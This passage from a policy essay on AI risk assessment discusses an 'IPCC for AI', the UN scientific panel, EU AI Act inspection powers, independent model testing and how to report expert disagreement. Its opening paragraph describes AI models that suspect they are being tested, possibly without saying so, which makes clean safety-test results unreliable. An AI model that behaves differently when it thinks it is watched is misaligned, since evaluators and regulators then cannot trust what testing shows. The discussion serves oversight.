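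Suppose testers run 1,000 scenarios and see no dangerous behaviour. By the same formula, they could rule out a rate above 0.3%. If the model suspected a test in 960 of the scenarios and testers discard those results as uninformative, only 40 remain and the rate could be as high as 7%. Discarding all 960 is pessimistic, because a model may suspect a test and still behave as it normally would. But it may also notice a test without writing this down, in which case even the remaining 40 scenarios would be unreliable.

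### Proposals for an "IPCC for AI"

In 2018, Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI modelled on the IPCC. The Global Partnership on AI, which they launched two years later, mostly ran expert projects and did not produce regular global assessments. Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the company Inflection AI, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, revived the idea of a panel in the Financial Times in October 2023. The idea usually refers to either a standing body that assesses the science regularly or one whose conclusions governments also approve. The UN now has a body of the first kind, but governments do not approve its conclusions.

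Before the General Assembly settled the panel's design, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise. An Advisory Council could amend the text and approve the final report, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority. This would stop one or two governments from blocking a finding, as they can at the IPCC. But while a majority like the 117 to 2 vote on the panel's members would pass almost any text, it would still leave the United States, whose companies build many of the leading models, outside the agreement.

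Full government approval has a stronger case in principle, because a country finds it harder to dispute a sentence it has agreed to. But it would delay the reports. If the slower doubling rate continued for the six and a half years of a typical IPCC cycle, agents would be able to handle tasks more than 2,000 times as long as at the start. The trend may not last, but even a much smaller change would make a report obsolete before governments had approved it. Governments would also probably fight hardest over the findings that affected their own companies and armed forces.

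Short, frequent updates are the most practical alternative. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio and two co-authors, explains why they began publishing "Key Updates" between editions of the Safety Report. These can correct an outdated figure within months, but reviewers have less time to catch mistakes. Oweke notes that the UN panel's briefs will likewise get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. Small governments may also struggle to read everything. It would make sense to update measurements of capability and incidents several times a year and leave slower questions, such as the effect on wages, to the annual report.

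Another option is to let scientists write the assessment and have a separate political body respond to it. The UN has done this by creating the panel and the Dialogue together. The ozone treaty works similarly, but its members can tighten binding limits after hearing from their scientists, while the Dialogue has no power to regulate. Countries are due to agree on "common understandings" about priorities before the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, but these would fall far short of a rule requiring action when the panel reports a particular danger.

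The EU has gone further with its AI Act of 2024, which lets the Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and run its own tests. A panel of independent scientists can ask the Commission to request information, and can issue a formal alert about a model it suspects of posing a serious risk. An alert allows the Commission to use its powers but doesn't require it to.

A right to inspect companies' models would improve the evidence more than any change in how panels approve their text. Companies object that outsiders could leak trade secrets or help thieves steal a model, and theft is a serious worry when the model could assist an attack. A UN panel with American, Chinese and Russian members is therefore a poor candidate for direct access. National institutes or approved testers could inspect the models instead, then give the panel their findings and explain what they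 had seen and what they had to leave out. Readers would still have to trust the testers, as they now have to trust METR about the examples Anthropic withheld.

United Nations University (2025), the UN's research arm, recommends drawing on knowledge from the private sector while avoiding conflicts of interest. The smoking committee did this in 1964 by questioning researchers who could not vote. An AI panel could also question company engineers, who often know things no one has published, without giving them a vote.

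### When experts disagree

The most basic objection to an IPCC for AI is that there may be no consensus to report. Climate scientists had a long temperature record to study, and they still argued about warming for decades before the IPCC first called human influence "unequivocal". AI researchers disagree about whether current methods will lead to systems that escape human control, and some consider the question a distraction from harms that are already happening. The first Safety Report says that its contributors still disagreed on several questions, "minor and major".

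The UN panel's report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. Tucker and colleagues argue that this obscures the disagreements the panel is supposed to document. They have a point, since a government can't tell from that phrase whether two members or fifteen objected to a finding. On some questions, though, the panel set out conflicting evidence. It reported that employment of young American workers in jobs exposed to AI had fallen by about 15% relative to others, while Danish data showed almost no effect. It attributed the difference partly to national institutions and concluded that nobody can yet describe the overall effect on jobs with confidence.

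Disagreement about catastrophic risk needs the same treatment, because an average of experts' estimates can misrepresent all of them. Suppose that half of a panel's members put the chance of some disaster at 1% and the other half at 20%. The average is 10.5%, which none of them believes. A minister who heard only that figure would not learn that the experts were split into two groups, or what evidence would bring them closer. An honest report would give both estimates, explain the reasons for each, and identify experiments or company records that could show who was wrong.
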